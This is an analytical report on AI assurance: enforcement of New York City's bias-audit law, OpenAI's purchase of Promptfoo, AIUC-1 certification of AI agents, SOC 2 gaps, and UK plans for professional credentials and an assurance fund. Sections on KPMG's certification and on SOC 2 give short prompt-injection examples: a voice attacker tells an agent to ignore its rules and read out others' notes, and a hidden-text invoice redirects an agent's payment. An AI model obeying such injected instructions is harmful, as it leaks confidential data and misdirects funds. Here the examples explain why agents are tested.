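The risk of a fine was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential problems, which may involve fewer than 17 companies, concern the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and how employers posted the results.

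Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published audits, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and its review could not have caught employers that had published nothing.

For those, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. It said in testimony on another bill that it had not received many, and that it was taking an "education-first approach". The lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them also would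 not know to complain.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will route complaints better and ask the city's technology office for help. But it declined to find out why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit if employers expected tougher enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

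Enforcement may have become more serious since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive cases at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A few large fines would probably increase demand for bias audits more than auditors' claims about the quality of their work.

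### What a narrow mandate buys

Local Law 144 brought auditors little work. Eleven auditors produced 44 public reports in about 16 months, an average of four each. Holistic AI and DCI produced about nine each. Even at a hypothetical $50,000 a report, nine reports would bring in $450,000, enough for a very small team. Unpublished audits would add to this, but there is no sign in the public record that a company could grow large on this law alone.

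The law's narrow requirements also affect what employers buy. They specify which ratios the auditor must calculate, and an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for anything else. Calculating these ratios is easy to automate, so auditors compete mostly on price. An auditor that wanted to run the tool itself, test it on matched applications and follow the results to final job offers would have to charge more for work the law does not require.

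Other states have not copied the mandate. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment since January 2026, and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Neither state requires a bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's bias tests when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test, but they can do so in-house and keep the results private.

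New York City left the scope of the audits to employers, set no standard for the data, kept no public register and hardly checked who had complied, so its experience does not show that compulsory audits must fail. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. The regulator could then at least see which employers had stopped submitting them.

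### Flawed measures in governance tools

An audit or a piece of software can also be wrong because its measures are wrong. DSIT cites a finding that 38% of AI governance tools contain potentially harmful measures. That figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. The report reviewed 18 tools that governments and international organisations used, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so 38% is about seven tools.

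According to Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting*, the report counts guidance documents, self-assessment questionnaires and technical frameworks as tools. Some of the faulty tools relied on measures that earlier research had shown to be unsuitable outside their original use. The four-fifths rule illustrates the problem. It was designed for hiring, where a large difference in selection rates is a useful warning. But two groups may have different rates of cancer, so if detection software gives them equal rates of positive results, it could be missing cases in one group.

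IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* lists other faults, including poor vetting before release and missing documentation. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the tools, and they also build many of the systems these tools measure.

The study shows that official endorsement does not guarantee quality. It covered only 18 public-sector tools, so its 38% figure cannot be used to estimate how much commercial assurance software is faulty. Buyers of commercial software usually have even less information about quality, and can reasonably ask vendors for published evidence that each measure works for their kind of system.

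### Venture funding and the sale of Promptfoo

Promptfoo was sold to OpenAI about two years after its founding. It raised $18.4 million in July 2025, bringing its total funding to more than $23 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. SecurityWeek puts the company's value after that round at $86 million. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives a value of $119 million and a round of $22 million. Both cite the data company PitchBook, so the valuation is uncertain by more than a third. The investors included Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz.

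OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It plans to build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, because it believes businesses need systematic ways to test agents and record the results. Including the technology in the platform is useful because a company that would never have bought a separate testing tool may use one that is already there.

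The sale affects how far the tests can be trusted as evidence. Before it, a bank could use Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic, and the company that wrote the tests had no stake in the result. Now that OpenAI owns the tests, it could gain an advantage without falsifying anything, by having its engineers focus on attacks that rivals' models handle badly or by being slow to add attacks that its own models fail. Customers might also worry that OpenAI could see the weaknesses they find in their products.

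Some of Promptfoo's tools are open source, which limits the danger. Anyone can read the published tests, run them without OpenAI and add new ones, although somebody has to keep adding them as models and attacks change. The loss of independence also matters less than it would for an auditor, because Promptfoo mainly sold a tool that developers used on their own systems, and a developer looking for its own faults can use a tool from any supplier. The loss becomes a problem when a vendor presents the results to a customer as outside evidence.

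New York's law, despite its faults, disqualifies an auditor who works for the vendor of the tool, so OpenAI's staff could not audit an OpenAI hiring tool. A bank buying an AI agent has to write that condition into its own contract. The condition should also cover changes of ownership, because the agent's developer may buy an independent tester after the bank signs.

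## Certification of AI agents under AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A bank that does not want to write its own conditions for testing an AI agent can ask the vendor for an AIUC-1 certificate. To get one, the vendor must let an auditor examine its controls and testers attack the agent, whereas a SOC 2 report covers only controls. AIUC, which owns the standard, also runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents.

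### The standard and its authors

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC launched in San Francisco in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) puts the company's funding at $40 million by September 2026.

AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The AIUC-1 home page names technical contributors from Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, Visa and Stanford. A consortium of corporate security chiefs, which grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 by August, also helps shape the standard. Many of the chiefs' employers buy AI agents and would suffer if a certified one failed, so they have a reason to want strict requirements. But some of the technical contributors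 work for companies that sell agents. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company.

The six areas of AIUC-1 cover different kinds of failure. If a bank's customer service agent revealed a customer's balance to someone else, that would be a data and privacy failure. Taking orders from a hacker would be a security failure, an abusive reply would be a safety failure, and an invented interest rate would be a reliability failure. Accountability concerns who at the company answers for the agent. More surprisingly for an office software standard, the society area requires guardrails against helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

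According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, AIUC marks each requirement as mandatory or optional. Two certified vendors may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer who cares about an optional one has to ask for the audit report.

AIUC drew much of AIUC-1's content from existing documents and turned it into requirements that an auditor can check. When Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, it named four of these documents: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs. ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, and the OWASP list covers the most serious security weaknesses in applications built on language models. KPMG (2026) lists the EU AI Act instead of ATLAS. Neither list includes a frontier safety framework, although those frameworks, like AIUC-1,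 cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. An AIUC-1 certificate also does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act. For example, the Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and AIUC-1 has no equivalent requirement.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. Frequent revision is sensible when attackers find new methods every few months, but certificates issued a year apart may rest on different requirements. The quarterly schedule also leaves outsiders little time to object. The AICPA has given the public at least eleven weeks to comment on its draft SOC 2 criteria, which is most of the time between AIUC-1 revisions.

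### KPMG's certificate, from application to renewal

In August 2026 KPMG's US firm became the first of the Big Four to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. CFO Dive reports that the certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. An agent like this could repeat one client's secrets in work for another, or credit an expert with advice they never gave. KPMG had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI since November 2025.

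KPMG has not described each step of its certification, but the auditors and the Cloud Security Alliance have described the usual process. Sensiba begins by defining the agent it will assess, identifying the people responsible for it and reviewing how it is built. KPMG's certificate covers only aIQ Capture, so it is not evidence about the firm's other agents.

The next step is a gap assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team does the assessment and helps the company fix any problems it finds. The Alliance says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

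The auditor then reviews the company's policies and, according to Sensiba, its production code, configuration and logs. Suppose KPMG had a policy of deleting interview recordings after 30 days. The auditor could read the code that deletes them, check the setting in the live system and look for the deletions in the logs. A policy review alone would miss a setting that someone had changed to 300 days. KPMG's announcement does not name the auditor.

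The testers attack the agent. They ran more than 900 technical tests on aIQ Capture, covering invented answers, risky subjects, harmful content and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material an agent processes. In a voice interview, for example, an attacker could tell the agent to ignore its rules and read out notes from someone else's interview. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may have found minor ones, and KPMG has not published how the testers decided what counted as minor.

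Even a perfect result would leave some risk. If an agent resists all of n attacks chosen at random, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 900 tests, this limit is 0.33%, or about one attack in 300. An attacker who made 500 attempts at that rate would have roughly an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The 900 tests were also divided among several kinds of failure. If a quarter of them were prompt injections, the limit for those would be 1.3%. Real attackers also do not choose attacks at random, and they tend to repeat whatever works.

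Published test counts are hard to compare. Mindgard reports more than 5,000 scenarios, Schellman "thousands", and UiPath more than 2,000. KPMG's 900 may be lower because its agent does fewer things, or because AIUC counts a "technical test" differently from a "scenario". Neither UiPath nor KPMG has published the share of attacks that succeeded.

Once the agent passes, AIUC issues the 12-month certificate. KPMG's first quarterly retest would have been due around November 2026, and its renewal is due in August 2027. By then AIUC will probably have revised the standard about four times. A vendor that updates its agent every week could release a dozen versions between quarterly tests. Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly result as well as the certificate.

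Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not remove the risk. She said that not every agent needs one, and that the amount of testing should depend on what an agent can do and what it has access to. By that standard, aIQ Capture, which conducts interviews inside the firm, seems less urgent to certify than an agent that pays invoices. KPMG also sells AI assurance, which gave it another reason to have its own agent certified. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG.

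### How many certificates AIUC has issued

AIUC does not appear to have published the number of AIUC-1 certificate holders. Company announcements and customer lists name at least nine: UiPath, Fin, ElevenLabs, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable, Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine. BlackLine, which makes finance software, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The total is probably higher, since not every company issues a press release.

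The announcements suggest that the scheme is young. KPMG is the first Big Four firm to hold a certificate, BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform", and Fieldguide (2026) the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. Fewer companies could claim to be first in such broad categories if hundreds held certificates.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to its STAR Registry, a public list of companies that have passed security assessments. Buyers can now use the registry to confirm that some certificates are genuine. The listing is not an independent endorsement of AIUC-1, because the Alliance helped to develop the standard.

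### The division of labour

AIUC keeps more of the work for itself than the owners of older standards do.

| Task | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC, with its contributors | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Examines policies and controls | An accredited auditor | A certification body | An accounting firm |
| Attacks the product | AIUC | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme |
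| Issues the result | AIUC | The certification body | The accounting firm |
| Approves the assessor | AIUC | A national body such as ANAB or UKAS | State boards that license accountants |
| Sells related insurance | AIUC | Nobody in the scheme | Nobody in the scheme |

The auditor has a narrower role in AIUC-1 certification than in a SOC 2 engagement. Under its agreement with AIUC, Schellman collects the audit evidence, writes the detailed report and guides clients through certification. In a SOC 2 engagement, the accounting firm that does the work also signs the opinion.

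Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba have since joined Schellman as auditors, and BSI advertises an audit of operational controls for the same certificate. Sensiba first had provisional accreditation while it went through a witness audit, in which an assessor watches a new auditor handle a real client. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. A witness audit is a better test of an auditor than an exam. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS also use witness audits, but UKAS, unlike the accreditor for AIUC-1, does not sell the certificates.

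The scheme also includes insurance, which AIUC arranges through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks. AIUC uses the audit and the tests to judge how risky an agent is. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, became the first policyholder in February 2026. A company can hold a certificate without buying a policy, and KPMG's announcement does not mention one.

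Test results help an insurer only with the more common failures. Neely says AIUC's business is based on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If the chance of such a loss were one in 10,000 a year, the insurer would need to charge at least $20,000 a year to cover it. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would need to charge at least $200,000. The insurer cannot distinguish between these two probabilities from 900 clean tests, so the price depends mostly on judgement and on a limit on the payout.

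### Who checks AIUC

AIUC describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance. It earns more when more companies seek certificates, and companies are more likely to seek one they expect to get. If its staff help a client close gaps before testing the client's agent, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes, they are partly judging their own advice. Accountants' independence rules do not bind AIUC, and no accreditation body oversees it.

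The company responds that insurance keeps it honest. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo argue that a tester whose work backs an insurance policy has "skin in the game", because it loses money if it passes a dangerous agent. They add that the technical tests stop auditors from competing to be the most lenient, since an agent either withstands thousands of attacks or does not.

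Insurance gives a tester a reason to be accurate, but the incentive is only as strong as AIUC's share of the losses. At Lloyd's, the syndicates pay the claims, and a company that arranges policies for them often earns mainly commission. If AIUC earned 15% on a $100,000 premium and the insured AI agent then caused a $5 million claim, the syndicates would pay the claim and AIUC would keep its $15,000. Syndicates stop working with a partner that keeps sending them bad risks, so AIUC would still stand to lose business, but that loss would come later and cost it less than paying the claim.

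The incentive also does not apply to every certificate, because AIUC would have no insurance losses from certified companies that did not buy policies. And a policy covers the losses that a company has to pay for, so AIUC would lose nothing if customers were harmed but never found out or never sued.

The second argument is weaker, because AIUC chooses the attacks and decides what counts as passing. Easier tests would also produce clear passes and fails. The consortium is probably a better safeguard, since a security chief who had relied on a certificate would be angry to find it worthless. However, some participants have conflicting interests. Like UiPath, ElevenLabs is both a contributor and a certificate holder, according to *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page. KPMG joined the consortium when it received its certificate. Fieldguide's software for audit firms supports AIUC-1 audits, so the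 company gains if the scheme spreads.

None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The risk would be much smaller if another organisation accredited the auditors, or if AIUC published the pass rates and let outside researchers repeat a sample of the tests.

### What SOC 2 leaves out

Many buyers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, says on the AIUC-1 home page, "We need a SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 itself is not enough for agents because an agent can do harm even when every ordinary control works as intended.

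Suppose a vendor's agent reads a company's incoming email and pays its invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use a new bank account, and the agent obeys. An accountant who checked the vendor's controls on access, software changes and logging for a SOC 2 report could still find them in order, because nobody stole a password, the agent had permission to make the payment, the vendor had approved the latest software update, and the system logged the transaction.

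The SOC 2 criteria are general enough for a vendor to add a control against hidden instructions, such as a filter on incoming documents. The accountant would test this control, but would mainly check that the filter was on throughout the audit period. A filter that was always on but stopped only half of the attacks could pass, unless the vendor had committed to a success rate.

The AICPA's October 2026 draft deals with part of the problem. Umesh reports that it would add prompt manipulation and other AI risks to the points of focus, and that it also covers the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the management of training data. It would also merge overlapping criteria and drop unneeded ones. These changes would prompt an accountant to ask the vendor in the example about hidden instructions, but would not require anyone to test the agent with a fraudulent invoice.

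A second proposal followed on 17 November, on the criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description matters for AI because it shows readers what the accountant examined. If it mentions an "invoice processing module" but not the language model that runs it, a buyer has no reason to ask about prompt injection.

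### The joint AICPA and AIUC certification

Bramwell reports that on 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants from The Professions Cloud, says the certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, says it is in a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

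The combination would give the vendor of the invoice agent both an accountant's opinion on its controls and the results of attacks on the agent. Several companies already have both parts, including Fieldguide, which held a SOC 2 Type 2 report before it obtained its AIUC-1 certificate. For them, the joint version would mainly save duplicate work, since the same access controls and logs can serve as evidence for both. Buyers could ask for a single document. The timing also helps, because the attack tests are available now and the new SOC 2 criteria will not be compulsory until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

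The AICPA could also supply some of the outside scrutiny that AIUC lacks. Accountants who rely on a specialist's work in an attestation normally have to consider whether that specialist is competent and objective. If they had to do this for AIUC's tests before signing a joint report, an accountant who could lose their licence would examine AIUC's methods on every engagement. AIUC would gain the profession's reputation without this extra scrutiny if accountants instead attached its certificate to an ordinary SOC 2 report. The AICPA is not a neutral judge of which arrangement is better, because its name is now on the product.

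## Professional credentials in AI governance and audit

The quality of an AIUC-1 certificate or a SOC 2 report depends on the people who did the work, and buyers rarely meet them. A credential gives buyers some information about those people. Since 2024, several professional bodies have begun selling credentials in AI governance and audit. The UK government has also decided to build a profession of AI assurers before certifying their methods or accrediting their firms.

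### What the main credentials cover

A certificate of attendance shows that someone took a course. An examined certification also requires passing a test and, usually, further study to renew it. For professional registration, the registering body assesses a person's experience as well as their knowledge. A CV may list any of the three as a "certificate" or "qualification", so an employer has to ask which one it is.

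The AI Governance Professional (AIGP) is a certification from the IAPP, an association that grew out of the privacy profession. The IAPP opened the exam in 2024 to anyone, regardless of experience. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, and holders renew the certification every two years through continuing education.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold either ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification, which requires work experience, or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions. ISACA sells two related certificates, Advanced in AI Security Management and Advanced in AI Risk, to specialists in those fields.

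Lead auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001 teach people to plan and run an audit of an organisation's AI management system. They typically last about five days and end with an exam. Some issuers give the full title of lead auditor only to people who pass the exam and document enough audit experience.

The roadmap also lists a hands-on course for internal auditors on auditing AI. Internal auditors check their own employer's systems, so their work is first-party assurance regardless of their training.

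| | AIGP | Advanced in AI Audit | ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Anyone who passes | People who already hold an audit or accounting qualification | People who pass, sometimes with proof of audit experience |
| Laws and standards | One of four parts, including the EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF | Within governance and risk, 33% of the exam at launch | Mainly ISO/IEC 42001 itself |
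| How organisations build and run AI | Two of four parts, on development and on deployment | AI operations, 46% | As far as the standard requires |
| How to audit | No separate part | Auditing tools and techniques, 21% | The main subject |

None of these exams has a section on frontier safety frameworks, tests of dangerous capabilities or US state laws on frontier developers. These topics could come up under law or governance, but a candidate who had never read a frontier safety framework could still pass. That makes sense for someone who will audit a bank's chatbot, but it makes these credentials little help in choosing someone to assess the company that trained the underlying model.

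The exams also cover only some of the skills an auditor needs. Researchers working with the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that all auditors need to know about risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in, and must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society. Governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex systems. Multiple-choice exams can test knowledge of what the EU AI Act requires, but they are poor at testing practical skills such as finding the fault in a model that rejects too many women.

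### How much a credential tells an employer

Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants for AI audit jobs are competent. An exam passes 90% of the competent applicants and 40% of the others, so 54 competent and 16 incompetent applicants pass. An employer who hires only from those who passed raises the chance of getting a competent auditor from 60% to 77%. If the exam passes 80% of the incompetent applicants, the chance rises only to 63%. A certificate of attendance, which everybody on the course receives, leaves the chance at 60%.

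These numbers are invented, but they show why an employer would need to know how many unsuitable candidates the exam fails, since its value depends heavily on that. An issuer can find this out only by comparing exam results with the quality of people's later work. The roadmap cites no such comparison for any AI credential.

Assurance firms told researchers for the roadmap that they mostly train auditors themselves, because the relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use to an auditor. The roadmap lists the IAPP's certification among those that teach some of the relevant skills, along with training in cyber security, data science, software engineering and internal audit. But it found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing.

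Firms, especially small ones, also struggle to find and keep people with the right skills. This shortage could raise the pay of certified people even if the certificate didn't make them better at the job. Surveys by issuers are weak evidence on this point. The IAPP, for example, publishes a report on the AI governance profession and also sells the AIGP. If an issuer's survey found that certified people earned more, that could be because employers are more likely to pay for senior staff to take the exam. A useful study would follow people with similar jobs and experience before and after some of them became certified.

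The roadmap noted that none of the existing certifications came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and said their quality was hard to establish. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that the certifications are bad. An issuer can set and mark its exams well without having applied for accreditation, or may have accreditation from another country. The American body ANAB, for instance, has accredited ISACA's older CISA qualification. Accreditation also covers specific activities, so a body that UKAS has accredited to certify companies still needs separate approval to certify people.

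### Certifying people, methods or firms

To raise the quality of third-party assurance, the government considered supporting certification or registration of assurance professionals, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of the firms that employ them. It left the certification of AI products out of scope, so a scheme such as AIUC-1 would operate alongside whichever option it chose.

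Suppose a small firm audits a bank's credit-scoring tool for bias. Under the first option, the auditor would hold a professional certificate. Under the second, an outside body would have checked the firm's procedure for bias audits. Under the third, UKAS would have assessed the firm as a whole.

The faults in New York's bias audits suggest that exams, certified procedures and accreditation would address different problems. An exam might screen out auditors who do not understand how missing data can change an impact ratio. A certified procedure could forbid auditors to generate applicants' scores at random, which even a well-qualified auditor might do if the client had no data. Accreditation could expose a firm that had never failed a client, or one whose owner had a stake in the tool being audited.

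The government chose to start with professional credentials because it judged that they had the greatest potential to improve quality and growth in the near term. It thought the market was too immature for the other two options.

Certifying a process requires an agreed standard, and many AI standards are new and little used. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already uses one of them, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias as part of its testing service for algorithms and datasets. A certificate based on that standard could show that an auditor's methods are consistent. But assurers often combine several methods to suit the client, which makes it hard to decide what to certify. People may also take a certificate as a sign that experts agree on a method when they do not, and certification discourages the firm from changing the method later.

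Cost is another objection. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. According to the survey, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the expense. A similar scheme for AI might favour the larger accounting and certification firms over small specialists.

Assurance firms do such different work that a common set of accreditation requirements would be difficult to write. One firm may test chatbots by attacking them, while another reviews board policies. The government thought that the most feasible step for firms might be accredited certification of their management systems. This checks whether a firm is organised to deliver a consistent service, but a certified firm can still use a poor test.

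Some of these objections also apply to certifying people. Examiners have to decide what makes a good bias audit before they can test candidates on it, and if experts disagree, the exam has the same problem as a certified procedure. The government accepted that it would be premature to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard at once, and planned to identify the necessary skills first.

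Still, an auditor who understands statistics can change the test for a new kind of system without sending the method back for approval. A small firm can also pay for two exams more easily than for a year of certification. The UK Cyber Security Council set a precedent with its common standard for judging competence across cyber security specialisms.

An auditor's credentials do not guarantee a thorough audit, because the person who signs an audit rarely controls its budget. If a bank pays for two days of work, even an excellent auditor can do only what fits in that time. A buyer choosing between a thorough audit and a cheap, superficial one would learn from the credentials only that both auditors were qualified, which might make the cheap one look safer than it is. Professional rules can help if they require auditors to refuse work they cannot do properly and if someone enforces them.

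### The consortium under BCS

The roadmap promised a consortium to lay the foundations of the profession. DSIT launched it nine months later, in June 2026, for an initial year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it.

The first of its three core tasks is a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance. BCS says the code should cover independence and accountability, and that a professional register is a likely way for people to show that they follow it. A register would give the code some force, because the body that runs it could remove people who break the code. But assurers would lose nothing by staying off a voluntary register unless customers checked it.

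The second task is to develop a framework of the skills and competencies that assurers need. The framework has to come before any exam, and it should also make existing credentials easier to compare by showing employers, for instance, that a course covers the law but not statistical testing. The consortium will consider how people in cyber security, data science and internal audit could move into AI assurance without restarting their training.

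Third, the consortium will work out what information an assurer needs from a client for each type of work. The roadmap lists the limits of the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how the company monitors and changes the system, and the documents on its management. An assurer who reviews governance may need only the documents, while one who tests a model in depth may need to see its inner workings. Clients may withhold training data because it is confidential, or share more than necessary and create a security risk. Agreed guidelines would let the two sides settle what to share before signing a contract. Technology may also help. The roadmap cites a trial in which the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined created secure environments for testing AI.

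This third task may improve quality more than the other two, because even a skilled and honest auditor can find little without access. A professional body also has the least power over it, since the clients and the developers behind them would not be members.

BCS has since listed five workstreams, two of them new. One will examine data standards and how the UK's approach fits with those of the EU and the United States, which matters to assurers who want to work abroad. The other will recommend how to build the profession, including whether to use certification or registration. According to techUK, the first professional certification is likely to be in AI auditing, the most mature part of the field. The consortium's first-year work is therefore preparatory, and nobody will be able to earn a new government-backed credential at the end of it unless the plan speeds up.

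The core members include the organisations that would have to make any scheme work: UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Chartered Quality Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute brings a research group's view of the public interest, and Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall are members as independent experts. BSI is the only seller of AI assurance with its own seat in the core group. The others take part through an industry advisory group that techUK leads.

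Several members could gain from the result. BCS already offers a certificate in building AI ethically and has argued that the government should require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status. When the roadmap came out, BCS said its recommendations featured throughout. It may therefore end up running a register it campaigned for. BSI sells certification and training. Smith heads a company that helps AI providers comply with the EU AI Act, and Hall is NPL's strategic adviser on AI, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*.

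People who understand professional standards and have no connection with organisations that sell them would be hard to find, so the more practical safeguard is to separate the jobs. If BCS helps to write the framework, several bodies could offer exams based on it, and UKAS could accredit those bodies. UKAS would need to stay out of the scheme's design because it would be assessing the bodies that use it.

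By late September 2026 the three core tasks were still in progress. techUK planned to use an event that month to test the emerging skills framework against practitioners' experience. Three months is too soon to expect a finished code or framework. The first good time to judge the work will be the summer of 2027, when the initial year ends.

### The £11 million innovation fund

The roadmap also created the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI. The government argued that investors had little reason to pay for this research and that assurers rarely saw how developers built their systems. The fund could support work on systems anywhere between the developer and the final user, whereas the AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI. The first round was due to open for applications in spring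 2026.

Most of the money appears to have gone to a single public laboratory before then. On 29 January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which NPL called a "cornerstone" of the fund. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the work at £10.5 million excluding VAT, from April 2026 to March 2030. Greenberg's *UK Launches New Centre for AI Measurement* links that sum to the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million.

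If the whole contract, before VAT, came out of the £11 million fund, only £0.5 million would be left for other recipients. The government's Fairness Innovation Challenge gave about the same amount, just over £500,000, to four teams working on bias audits. The exact balance is uncertain because the contract is worth £12.6 million with VAT, which is more than the entire fund. Either the £11 million excludes VAT or some of the money came from another budget.

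DSIT awarded the contract directly, on the grounds that competition was absent for technical reasons and there was no reasonable alternative supplier. The case for NPL is fairly strong. It is the UK's national measurement institute, and assurers need common ways to measure, for example, how often an agent gives a wrong answer and how uncertain that figure is. A private company has little reason to pay for a method that all its competitors can use. The case against is that the roadmap described a fund open to applications from a sector of small firms, which will now benefit mostly through the centre's research and support.

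The published performance targets are low. NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events each year. It must also take on at least three joint research projects or industry engagements in total and meet a target for outreach. A centre with about £2.6 million a year could meet all of these targets without producing a test that any assurer uses. The notice includes support for companies that develop and check new assurance products, but there is no published target for how many products reach the market.

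No open round or other award has appeared in the public record. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, described the fund as active in late July but listed no awards. In September techUK was still writing about what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". That month NPL opened a consultation on AI testing, in which it asked for evidence and offered no grants. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes the consultation as a way to decide which problems the centre should address first. The programme for the centre's official launch on 10 November was to include information on future funding, so a round may yet come through NPL.

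The fund was small even compared with the government's other spending on AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that, the day before the consortium's launch, ministers announced £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, 18 times the assurance fund.

### What the Burnham government has kept

DSIT wrote the roadmap under Keir Starmer's government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and divided its work among others. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department. The document did not specify who would be responsible for AI assurance. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that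 ministers admitted in September that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to another department.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, is still in charge of AI and now has a seat at the cabinet table, as he said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). But his emphasis has changed. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), his statement to Parliament on the same day, 12 October, covers government tests of the most advanced models, stronger cyber defences and plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. It does not mention the roadmap, the consortium or the innovation fund.

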